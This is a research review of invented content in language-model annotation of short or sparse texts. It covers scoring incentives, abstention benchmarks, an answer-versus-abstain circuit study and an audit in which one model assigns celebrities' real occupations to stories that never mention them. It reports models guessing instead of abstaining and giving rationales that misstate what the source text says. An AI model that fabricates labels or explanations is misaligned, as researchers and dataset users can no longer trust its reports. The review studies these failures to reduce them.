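# Invented content in language-model labels and explanations of short or sparse texts, and how to reduce it

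## Short and sparse texts, labels and explanations: what counts as invented content

Text annotation means labeling pieces of text according to written rules, such as marking a product review as positive or negative or assigning an industry code to a survey answer. Trained coders and crowd workers used to do most of this work. Researchers, statistics offices and companies now give much of it to large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting likely next words, and they often ask for a sentence explaining each label. When a text does not contain enough information to answer the question, models often answer anyway, supplying an occupation, a topic or a motive that appears nowhere in the text. These answers look like any others in the finished dataset.

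The running example is a made-up post: "Well, that went great. Again." Suppose a researcher wants a language model to give the post's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), the target of that sentiment, a topic from a fixed list (work, sport, politics, transport and so on), and a one-sentence reason.

### From a post to a training set

The post is the source text. The researcher puts it into a prompt with a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for applying it. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, treat the codebook as part of the measuring instrument because the label depends on its rules as well as on the model. Codebooks can be long. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations* (2026) reproduces a prompt with 30 category entries for sorting sentences from party manifestos. The prompt ends by asking for only the best-fitting label.

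Other researchers want an explanation as well as a label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) defines a fixed output format with a score from 0 to 2 and a free-text field for the reasoning. Its example prompt requires a detailed explanation with every score, "even if the scoring seems obvious". A short written reason of this kind is called a rationale.

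The researcher then usually checks a sample of the labels against labels from human coders and computes an agreement score such as F1, which falls both when the model assigns a category wrongly and when it misses cases of it. Researchers may not check the rationales at all. The Data Science Campus, a unit of the UK's statistics office, built a prototype that returned five things for each survey answer: whether the answer was codable, a code, a list of candidate codes, a follow-up question and the reasoning. The team compared the codes with those of clerical staff but did not evaluate the reasoning.

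Labels and explanations that pass the checks go into a dataset. A social scientist may run regressions on it, or an engineer may use it to train another model, with the labelling model as the "teacher". *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys this second use and counts rationales and written feedback as annotations alongside labels. Unless someone adds a marker, a training record doesn't show which words of a rationale are based on the post and which the teacher added.

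Social scientists are the best documented users. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on model annotation for tasks such as sentiment, stance and hate speech. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 disregarded validation. In official statistics, the Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist* helps turn free-text answers about people's jobs into industry codes, though it had not yet been deployed when the office described it. *SOCbot* (2026) applies language models to occupations. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, cite platforms that use language models to moderate content, and an Iowa school district that in 2023 had ChatGPT screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts".

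### Short, silent and ambiguous

A text is sparse for a given question when it contains little or no information on that question, and silent when it contains none. Length is a poor guide to whether a text can support a label. The six words "I absolutely loved it, thank you" are enough to label sentiment, while a two-page hotel review may not show the reviewer's age. When the statistics office assigns industry codes, "Primary School" maps directly to a code but "School" does not. Under the older procedure, the office accepted whatever the respondent had typed and assigned the best-fitting code. Survey Assist asks the respondent another question instead.

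Whether a text lacks the information needed for a label also depends on how the researcher has defined the variable. In an example from Fang and colleagues, annotators score how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets a 0 because it has no details, so the lack of detail is itself evidence for the score, but the goal doesn't show which subject the student is studying. Under a similar rule in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a purely factual text counts as "not evaluative". For occupation, however, the lack of any mention of a job is not evidence that the person is without one. Fang and colleagues warn that some constructs, including personality traits, are hard to capture from social media posts, and that a better model will not make up for the missing signal.

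An ambiguous text carries information that fits more than one reading. The sentiment of the example post is ambiguous because the post is probably sarcastic but possibly sincere. The post contains nothing about a topic, so its topic is missing rather than ambiguous. In *Why Don't You Do It Right*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) studied why human annotators disagree. As *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises it, their taxonomy treats ambiguity and missing information as separate categories, alongside sloppy work and subjectivity.

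The difference between silent and ambiguous texts matters for labeling. When a text is silent, abstaining is the honest choice, and the codebook can permit it through an escape value, an allowed answer such as "cannot determine". Using the same escape value for an ambiguous text loses information. The post is very likely either a complaint or a boast and very unlikely to be neutral, and a researcher might want to record that.

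Sometimes the text is clear but the codebook is ambiguous. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one legitimate meaning of such a term and bypasses the human debate over it. This can do damage, but the model has not invented anything about the text, and only a clearer rule would help.

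A researcher also has to decide whether neighbouring text counts as part of the source. The prompt in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* includes the neighbouring rows and allows their use as context, for instance to resolve a pronoun, but requires the label to refer only to the target text. If the row above the example post read "Third cancelled train this week", then "that" would have a plausible referent, and the topic "transport" would be supported unless the codebook excluded neighbouring rows.

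### Contradicting the text, adding to it, and being right anyway

The usual word for invented output is hallucination, and the main distinction between types comes from research on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material in the source, and extrinsic when it adds material that a reader could not infer from the source. Later surveys, including *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), simplify the distinction to whether the output contradicts the source or adds to it. A rationale for the example post that described "a first attempt gone wrong" would be intrinsic because it contradicts the word "Again". "Frustrated after another bad meeting" would be extrinsic because it adds a meeting.

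Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as invented content. Annotation could not work without this exemption because most labels are inferences, as when a post is labeled "negative" without containing that word.

An output is faithful if it agrees with the source text and the instructions, and factually true if it agrees with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) bases its classification on this distinction. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When the user asks where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful.

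Papers define "extrinsic" differently. Bang and colleagues use it for content inconsistent with a model's training data and call content that the input does not support "intrinsic", so they would class the made-up meeting as intrinsic, while Maynez and colleagues would class it as extrinsic. Huang and colleagues at one point define extrinsic content as something that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify, which would exclude every true addition. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore count different things. "Unsupported content" is a safer term for annotation. It covers anything in a label or rationale that the source text neither states nor clearly implies, whether or not it is true.

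*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), an audit of three commercial models, classifies labels by both whether the text supports them and whether they are true of the person. The table below applies this scheme to a text that names a famous actor, with a codebook instruction to label the occupation stated or implied.

| | True of the person | Not true of the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | The text describes an actor; label "actor" | The text describes a plumber; label "plumber" |
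| **Not supported by the text** | The text mentions only a choir; label "actor" | The text mentions only a choir; label "teacher" |

"Plumber" is a valid label even though the actor is not a plumber, because the text may be mistaken or may be about someone else with the same name. For the text about the choir, the right label is "cannot determine". "Actor" would be what Wang and Song call "factually correct but methodologically invalid".

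Labels that are true but unsupported by the text are a more serious problem than they seem, because ordinary validation tends to approve them. A check against an encyclopedia confirms the label, human coders who recognise the actor may fill in the same occupation themselves, and a random sample will rarely include a sparse text about a celebrity. The error affects only people whose names the model recognises, so a famous person gets a fuller record than an unknown one on identical evidence. This biases any comparison between groups that differ in fame.

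Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations from older summarisers were false, so a fact-check would have caught most of them. It would have missed nearly all the unsupported labels for famous names in Wang and Song's audit, because those labels were true. The tasks differ, and celebrities are the people who appear most in training data, so the contrast does not show that unsupported content in general is now mostly true.

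Nobody can look up what "that" was in the example post. A guess of "work" may be right or wrong, but the dataset contains nothing that could settle it, so we can test only whether the text supports the guess.

### The post, field by field

| Field | What the words license | Fair inference | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The writer calls something "great" | Negative, by way of sarcasm | Fury at a particular person |
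| Target | "That", an event or outcome | Something that has happened before | The writer's manager; a product launch |
| Topic | Nothing | None, so "cannot determine" | Work, sport, transport |
| Reason | A quotation of the wording | "Great" followed by a clipped "Again" suggests a repeated disappointment | "The writer is frustrated after another failed meeting" |

"Negative" is the best label for sentiment, though a comedian could write the same words sincerely after a second good night. If the codebook asked for literal wording, "positive" would be correct. The accurate value for the target is an unnamed event, which may look useless in a spreadsheet, but the text contains no further detail.

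The reason field needs the closest reading, because one sentence can mix inference and invention. In "frustrated after another failed meeting", "frustrated" is a fair inference and "Again" in the post supports "another", but nothing in the post supports "meeting". The sentiment label may still be correct, so an accuracy score for sentiment would miss the error. The invention can also affect how other fields are judged. A meeting in the rationale makes the topic "work" seem supported, and a reviewer who reads the record without the post will find it consistent.

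The line between fair inference and invention is not always this clear, even for people. Tai and Li cite a codebook for sorting statements about European Council summits into categories such as credit-claiming and blame-shifting. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who applied the released codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suspect that some of the original team's conventions were never written down. If so, some accusations that a model invented content are really disputes about unwritten rules. But no plausible convention would let a coder infer the made-up meeting from those five words.

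### When an addition is welcome

Some additions do no harm, and some improve the result. Maynez and colleagues note that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. In their study, more than three quarters of the reference summaries, written by BBC journalists, contained unsupported material. They accept hallucinations that are factually correct and improve the summary, but note that researchers have reached no consensus on this. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that factual additions could improve summaries. Rationales can contain harmless background too. For example, a remark that sarcasm often takes the form of praise makes no claim about the writer of the post.

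Whether the argument applies to labels depends on what the variable should measure. A correct date from outside the article helps a summary inform its reader. But if a political scientist wants to know how often posts mention the author's occupation, a correct occupation from outside the post makes the count wrong, because the variable then mixes what people wrote with what the model had already learned about them.

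Survey coding is a harder case because the Office for National Statistics wants to know the respondent's actual industry and uses the typed answer only to find it. A correct guess for "School" would be useful, but a model that always guessed "primary" because primary schools are common would miscode every secondary school teacher who gave that answer, and an analyst couldn't identify them from the code alone. Asking the respondent "what type of school?" gets the office both the true answer and the text to support it. Nobody can ask the author of an archived post a follow-up question, so the topic of "Well, that went great. Again." has to stay at "cannot determine", even for a researcher who cares only about the facts.

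## Theory: why a model fills a gap instead of saying it cannot tell

Suppose a researcher wants the sentiment of a post that reads, in full, "Platform 4." The post contains no opinion. A model that has to choose between "negative" and "positive" still has something to go on, because training has given it expectations about posts in general. These expectations are its prior, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a text should change them:

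posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a writer in a negative mood would produce this exact text, divided by the probability that a writer in a positive mood would. A furious complaint has a ratio far above 1. A text that gives no sign of mood, such as "Platform 4", has a ratio near 1 because people in either mood write it about equally often.

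Suppose the prior probability of "negative" is 0.55, which gives prior odds of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A post with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 raises the odds to 1.28, a probability of about 0.56, so reading the post moves the estimate by about one percentage point. That estimate is reasonable, but a model that must print a single label and always picks the likeliest one will write "negative" for this post and every other uninformative post with similar numbers. It would label all of a thousand such posts "negative", although its own probabilities imply that about 440 of the writers were in a positive mood. Picking labels at random in proportion to their probabilities would correct the totals, but each label would still have as little support as before.

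When the list of labels is longer, the most probable label can have an even lower probability. If a codebook has ten topics, the model may choose "work" with a probability of only 0.2. It will choose an escape value such as "cannot determine" only if that is more probable than every topic, which it usually won't be if such answers are rare in the model's training data. If the field is required and has no escape value, the model cannot give that answer.

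This describes an ideal reasoner and may not match what a network computes, but it shows that a model can have reasonable beliefs and still produce a bad dataset. The figure of 0.56 is an estimate of how the writer feels, while the codebook's question is what the post expresses. For "Platform 4", the answer to that question is almost certainly "cannot determine".

### Why the reason follows the label

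A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. If the output format puts the label first, the label is part of that text when the model starts on the reason. Bayes' rule applies again:

P(reason | post, label) ∝ P(reason | post) × P(label | post, reason)

The last factor raises the probability of reasons that would make the label likely. Suppose the model has just written "work" as the topic of the post "Well, that went great. Again." Suppose also, again with made-up numbers, that from the post alone the model would mention a meeting in 5% of its reasons, and that "work" has a probability of 0.9 when the reason mentions a meeting and 0.2 otherwise. After the model writes "work", the probability that its reason mentions a meeting rises from 5% to about 19%. This increase comes entirely from the label,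 since the post is unchanged.

Asking for the reason first does not remove the problem, because if the model invents a meeting in the reason, "work" becomes the natural label. In either order, the second field tends to agree with the first, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right. This argument gives only the direction of the effect, and experiments are needed to measure its size in real rationales.

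### What guessing earns

Developers could in principle train a model to abstain when its best label has a probability of only 0.56. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining, however small p is.

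Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score of an answer is then p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the grader therefore sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer given with confidence 0.4 then has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should abstain. The table adds the "negative" label from the Platform 4 example.

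| Cost of an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at confidence 0.4 | Expected score at confidence 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.40 | −0.76 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −5.00 | −3.40 |

(The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is evidently the later version of the preprint. It has the same four authors, scoring argument and main theorems, and it uses the correct penalty of 3.

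The *Nature* version also adds an experiment. The team gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini. A developer who watches only accuracy would reject it. The team then stated the scoring in the prompt, as partial credit for abstaining. A credit of t creates the same incentive as an error cost of t/(1 − t): if abstaining earns 75% of a point, guessing pays only above 75% confidence. With the scoring stated, the safeguard improved every model's score. The models also abstained more as the credit rose, though not nearly enough. At credits of 75% and 90%, which correspond to costs of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard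 scored worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to everything. (Threats and promised rewards in labeling prompts are a cruder way of stating stakes, and need tests of their own.)

Researchers who validate labels can accidentally recreate the same incentive. If the human coders gave every post in the validation sample a topic, answering "cannot determine" can only lower a model's F1 score, so the researcher will choose the model or prompt that guesses.

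Penalizing errors only partly solves the problem in annotation. With a penalty of 1, which Kalai and colleagues consider arguably better than current practice, labeling "Platform 4" as "negative" still scores better on average than abstaining. The penalty also doesn't discourage labels that are true but unsupported, such as "actor" for the text about the choir, because it depends on confidence in the answer and not on support from the source.

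### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the scores that a network gives every token in its vocabulary just before it writes the first token of an answer. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Insufficient", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and subtracted the highest score among these from the highest score among all other tokens. They call the difference the commit-abstain margin. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

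They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 comes closest to annotation because its unanswerable questions look plausible, but the supplied passage does not contain the answer. MuSiQue has multi-step questions with a supporting document missing, and KUQ has questions that nobody can answer.

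The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation), so the networks carried information about whether a question had an answer. But the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find the parts responsible, the team put an adjustable gate on every attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) and every MLP sublayer (one that transforms the information at each position). They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. The components whose gates resisted this push form the "circuit", which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Those that promote answering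 are mostly in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining are in later ones. The team thinks the later components are often too weak to cancel the effect of the earlier ones. In support of this interpretation, multiplying the output of answer-promoting components by ten nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, while multiplying that of abstention-promoting components by a thousand still left many wrongful answers.

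Other results fit this account less well. Removing the answer-promoting components should have made the models abstain more, but changes from abstaining to answering far outnumbered changes the other way (31.7% against 3.4%). The paper's explanation is that these components also help the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and that removing them destroys this distinction. That is plausible, but it makes "answer-promoting" an imprecise name. The models' margins also favored abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, so a general bias towards answering cannot be the whole problem.

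A small classifier using the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than the models' own margin, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. It is not known whether the same circuit operates in labeling, where the prompt may already include "cannot determine" as one of several options. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

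### Priors that override the prompt

A strong association from training can override contrary evidence in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, but the person needs to bring the car.

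Their theory treats such errors as competition between two associations, one that fits the prompt and one that was more common in the training data. They prove that the odds of the wrong answer over the right one are at least roughly the ratio of the two associations' frequencies, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly each leads to its answer. The proof assumes that the prompt favors neither answer (a likelihood ratio of 1). This assumption fits a text that lacks the deciding information rather well, but it fits the team's test questions less well because each contains a deciding fact. A looser version of the result allows the prompt a limited influence.

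The larger test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question has a biography that could fit either person, plus one fact that rules out one of them. When the prompt identified the scientists only by name, error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. (The team used Gemini to help write the questions, so its lead may not mean much.) The team also tested knowledge of the deciding facts with two separate questions per pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, answered both correctly for 76.34% of the pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those cases, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain these errors. When the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, six of the eight model settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%.

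The second test has 500 everyday choices like the car wash, where the prompt itself states the constraint. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

A simple preference for famous names does not explain the scientist errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions, yet every model setting made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that specific links, such as one between a person and an award, draw the models to the wrong candidate. They did not measure how often those links occur in training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioral. The profile condition is encouraging for annotation, because the models nearly always followed written evidence when they had it. A sparse text offers no such evidence, and the study did not cover failures to abstain.

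### What models do when something is missing

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on false premises or have no known answer. Others lack context; in three math and science datasets, the team deleted everything before the final question. Larger models abstained on a barely higher share of the unanswerable questions than smaller ones did. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often made up the missing context and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made abstention worse.

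The best evidence for the scoring argument comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, lowered abstention. This is expected if the argument is right, because such training rewards correct answers but not a justified "I can't tell". The models tested are old by now, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The automatic judge that identified abstentions was also only 88% accurate on a hand-labeled sample, so small differences between models mean little.

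*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They wrote a second version of each of 142 factual questions, leaving out the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions. Requests for clarification or refusals to answer made up 33.7% of responses to the incomplete questions, ranging from 31.7% to 35.9% across models. The other responses were guesses, and only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated which person or thing the model had assumed or noted that context was missing.

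The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones. It rose because correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8% of all responses, while wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%. Readers had little warning from the wording, since 75.3% of all wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think", and wrong answers to incomplete questions were not significantly more hedged than those to complete ones.

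Taken strictly, the scoring argument implies that a model will never ask for clarification, so a rate of one third is partial evidence against it. Other stages of training presumably reward asking to some extent. The study also shows that coders can agree and both be wrong. Its two raters agreed on 92.5% of correctness labels, but a later audit found that both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team recoded 247 replies.

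A model can sometimes identify the gap when asked about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten older models whether questions were ambiguous, and most correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models had to answer the questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time, and even less often when the prompt included retrieved passages. The classification scores may overstate what the models know, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Part of their success may come from a habit of saying "ambiguous" whenever a prompt raises the possibility.

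Reasoning models provide more direct evidence because they write out their intermediate steps. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used a problem that asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. Models typically noted the missing rate within a few sentences, then assumed one and calculated a price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly noted in its reasoning that a premise was missing, it still went on to make up an answer more than 40% of the time.

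Li and Gu then trained the model on this one problem. They made a frozen copy of it and instructed the copy, in two sentences, to answer the question if it was answerable and otherwise abstain. The model in training didn't get this instruction. It wrote 32 attempts at the problem per step, and each step moved its word-by-word probabilities closer to the copy's. After ten steps, the share of unanswerable test questions that Qwen3-4B handled correctly had risen from 47.0% to 86.1%. Putting the instruction in the prompt, without training, achieved 74.8%. The test questions covered history and graduate-level science as well as mathematics, so the improvement extended beyond the subject of the training problem. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement.

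However, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and wrongful abstentions rose from zero to 3.2%. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were similar, but the smallest model, at 1.7 billion, improved only from 53.5% to 64.1% and did better with the prompt instruction alone. One example was not always enough, since two other unanswerable problems produced almost no gain. The team's method for picking good examples in advance had ranked the payphone problem 541st out of 599.

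### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no language model can avoid hallucination as a general problem solver. They picture a table with a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. They then define the "true" answers along the diagonal, so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question, and a small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many.

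The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on labeling. Its definition of hallucination covers any mismatch with the true answer, so even "I don't know" is a hallucination if the true answer is something else. The proof also shows only that each model fails on some set of true answers. A researcher who wants sentiment labels needs one particular set, in which the answer for posts that give no sign of sentiment is "cannot determine", and the proof does not show that models must fail on that set.

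A second argument for inevitability concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that a model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task, minus two usually small terms, one of which measures calibration (how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies). Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, so it must make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no mistakes.

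This theory concerns facts about the world. As *Innovation* (2026) describes it, the original framework by Kalai and Vempala has no prompts, and a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Inventing a meeting is a different kind of error, because "The writer is frustrated after another failed meeting" could appear in thousands of training documents and still have no basis in the post being described. The newer theorem includes prompts, so it could in principle cover source texts, but its worked examples are mostly facts such as birthdays.

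Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", which have had only pretraining. A system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Later training can move a language model toward this behavior but makes it less calibrated.

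Li and Gu's training result shows that such movement is possible in practice and takes few resources. But Qwen3-4B still mishandled 13.9% of the unanswerable questions after training, so the result does not show that a model can reach zero without giving up useful answers. A model that wrote "cannot determine" in every field would invent nothing, but it would also omit the sentiment of "Well, that went great. Again.", which a reader can reasonably infer.

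## Controlled experiments on labels: texts that leave out the attribute asked for

When a model labels someone as a musician but the text never mentions music, the label may be a guess based on a stray detail, or it may come from information the model already had about the person. The label alone doesn't show which. To address this problem in their audit, Wang and Song wrote short, dull stories about everyday life, made versions of each with famous and unknown names, and compared the labels.

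### Famous names in ordinary stories

The audit starts with the 1,000 articles about people that were viewed most on English Wikipedia in the year to October 2026. Five were not about individuals (one covered a dynasty, another a legal doctrine), which left 995 public figures, mostly from film and television, sport, music and politics. Each figure's occupation, country of residence, age and gender came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model that learned these facts in training could give them without reading the text, so Wang and Song call them memory labels.

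Each figure has up to four control names, 3,906 in total. For the singer Sheryl Crow, made-up examples are Sheryl Marsden (same first name), Paula Crow (same surname), Sheryl Crpw (one letter off) and Paula Marsden (a "synthetic" name, matched only on region and gender). A control name counts as a hit if the model gives it the famous person's label. All five names appear in identical text, so a general habit such as linking choirs with entertainers would raise the rate for every name without affecting the difference between them. Any difference therefore comes from the name, and the partial matches show whether half a name is enough to cause it.

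Each celebrity's name appeared in four kinds of story. The first openly contradicts the celebrity's real life, for example by making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. The second contradicts it through hints, such as a birth year and a job installing boilers. The third matches the real facts. The fourth leaves out every attribute asked for, as in a story where the person has joined a community choir and practises every evening, so "cannot determine" is the only valid answer in every field. The models had that option and were told to use only what the text "states or clearly implies", so the lack of such an option cannot explain the errors below.

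Wang and Song sent 121,594 prompts to each of three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 27 and 28 October 2026. When asked about each name on its own, the models recognised 93% to 99% of the public figures.

Before collecting any data, the researchers set aside 695 of the figures, together with their controls. They explored the results for the other 300, wrote down ten predictions per model, and locked the analysis plan. They then tested the predictions once on the 695, correcting for the number of tests. Patterns that arose by chance from the choice of the first 300 figures would probably not hold in the 695. Of the 30 predictions, 29 held. That count includes predictions of no effect, which are easier to satisfy, and all ten predictions for Claude were of this kind. The held-out figures appeared in the same kinds of story as the others, so the test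 can't show whether the results depend on how the stories were written.

### Contradiction and silence

When a story contradicted the celebrity's life, no model gave a remembered label for any field or name. Claude misread some hints about occupation (93.9% accuracy), but its wrong answers did not match the real person either.

When the stories left out the attribute asked for, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, gave the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same label to synthetic names. The gaps were 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country, and the rate for synthetic names was exactly zero.

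In one of these texts, a single sentence, Sheryl Crow enjoys going for long walks and grows vegetables in a small garden. GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her occupation as entertainment and gave the reason "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer". Someone might defend the label as background knowledge, but the reason is worse because it makes a false claim about the text, which mentions only her walks and her garden.

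The pattern across names suggests that unsupported labels come from knowledge of a particular person. Controls that shared only a first name or a surname produced no unsupported labels, and near misses produced them about 1% of the time. Lasting fame mattered more than the volume of page views, with an occupation gap of 30.7 points for people with sustained attention and 7.3 for those whose views came in a single month. Wang and Song also report a gap of zero among figures whom GPT-5.6 Luna did not recognise, but there were only 14 of them, and a zero would occur about 7% of the time even if the effect were as strong for them as for everyone else.

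Models probably ignore their memory in the contradicting stories, but use it for the gardening sentence, because only the stories suggest that the person is a namesake. A plumber in Winnipeg called Sheryl Crow, for example, can be read as a different Sheryl Crow. This explanation is a guess, since the audit did not ask the models whom they took the person to be, but it fits the success of a reminder about namesakes, described below.

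On this reading, the exact zero should not extend to texts that make false claims about the world, and it doesn't. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models questions that all of them could answer from memory, along with a convincing document that supported a wrong answer. The models usually adopted the document's answer, but the GPT and Claude models often kept their own. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Keeping the remembered answer may well be the right choice there, since the documents were false and the task was to answer correctly. Older results vary just as widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two experiments. In the first, from 2021, models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In the second, from 2024, models followed fluent, purpose-written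 passages 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

One could object to counting the Sheryl Crow label as an error, because her name is in the text and many readers would say that it "clearly implies" a singer. The codebook allows this reading, which may account for part of the 17 points. But if coders can use whatever a name brings to mind, their results will differ, and the model's stated reason did not present the label as an inference from her name.

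### What a fact check would make of these labels

GPT-5.6 Luna gave famous names 359 specific labels for occupation, age or country in stories that left out the attribute asked for, so the text supported none of them. Of these labels, 354 (98.6%) matched Wikidata: 163 of 167 occupations, 124 of 125 age brackets and all 67 countries.

These labels were more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions. When Wang and Song asked it about the figures it recognised, it got 91.3% of occupations and 87.2% of countries right. So it seems to have supplied missing attributes mainly where its recall was most reliable, as one would expect if it answers only above some level of confidence.

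A researcher who checked the 359 labels against an encyclopedia would find only five mistakes. But if the researcher used the labels to count how many texts mention an occupation, the result would be roughly 17% for celebrities and 0% for unknown people, even though the sentences are the same. Comparing each label with its text would expose the problem, as would rerunning the texts with invented names.

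### Threats and bonuses

People who write labeling prompts often add a line about speed or accuracy. Wang and Song tested three additions to the prompt, one at a time. The first told the model to work as fast as possible. The second warned that its labels would be compared with expert labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". The third promised a bonus each time the model chose a specific category instead of "cannot determine". The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's gap between famous and synthetic names, in percentage points, on texts that leave out the attribute.

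| Field | Standard prompt | Speed | Accuracy threat | Bonus for specific answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
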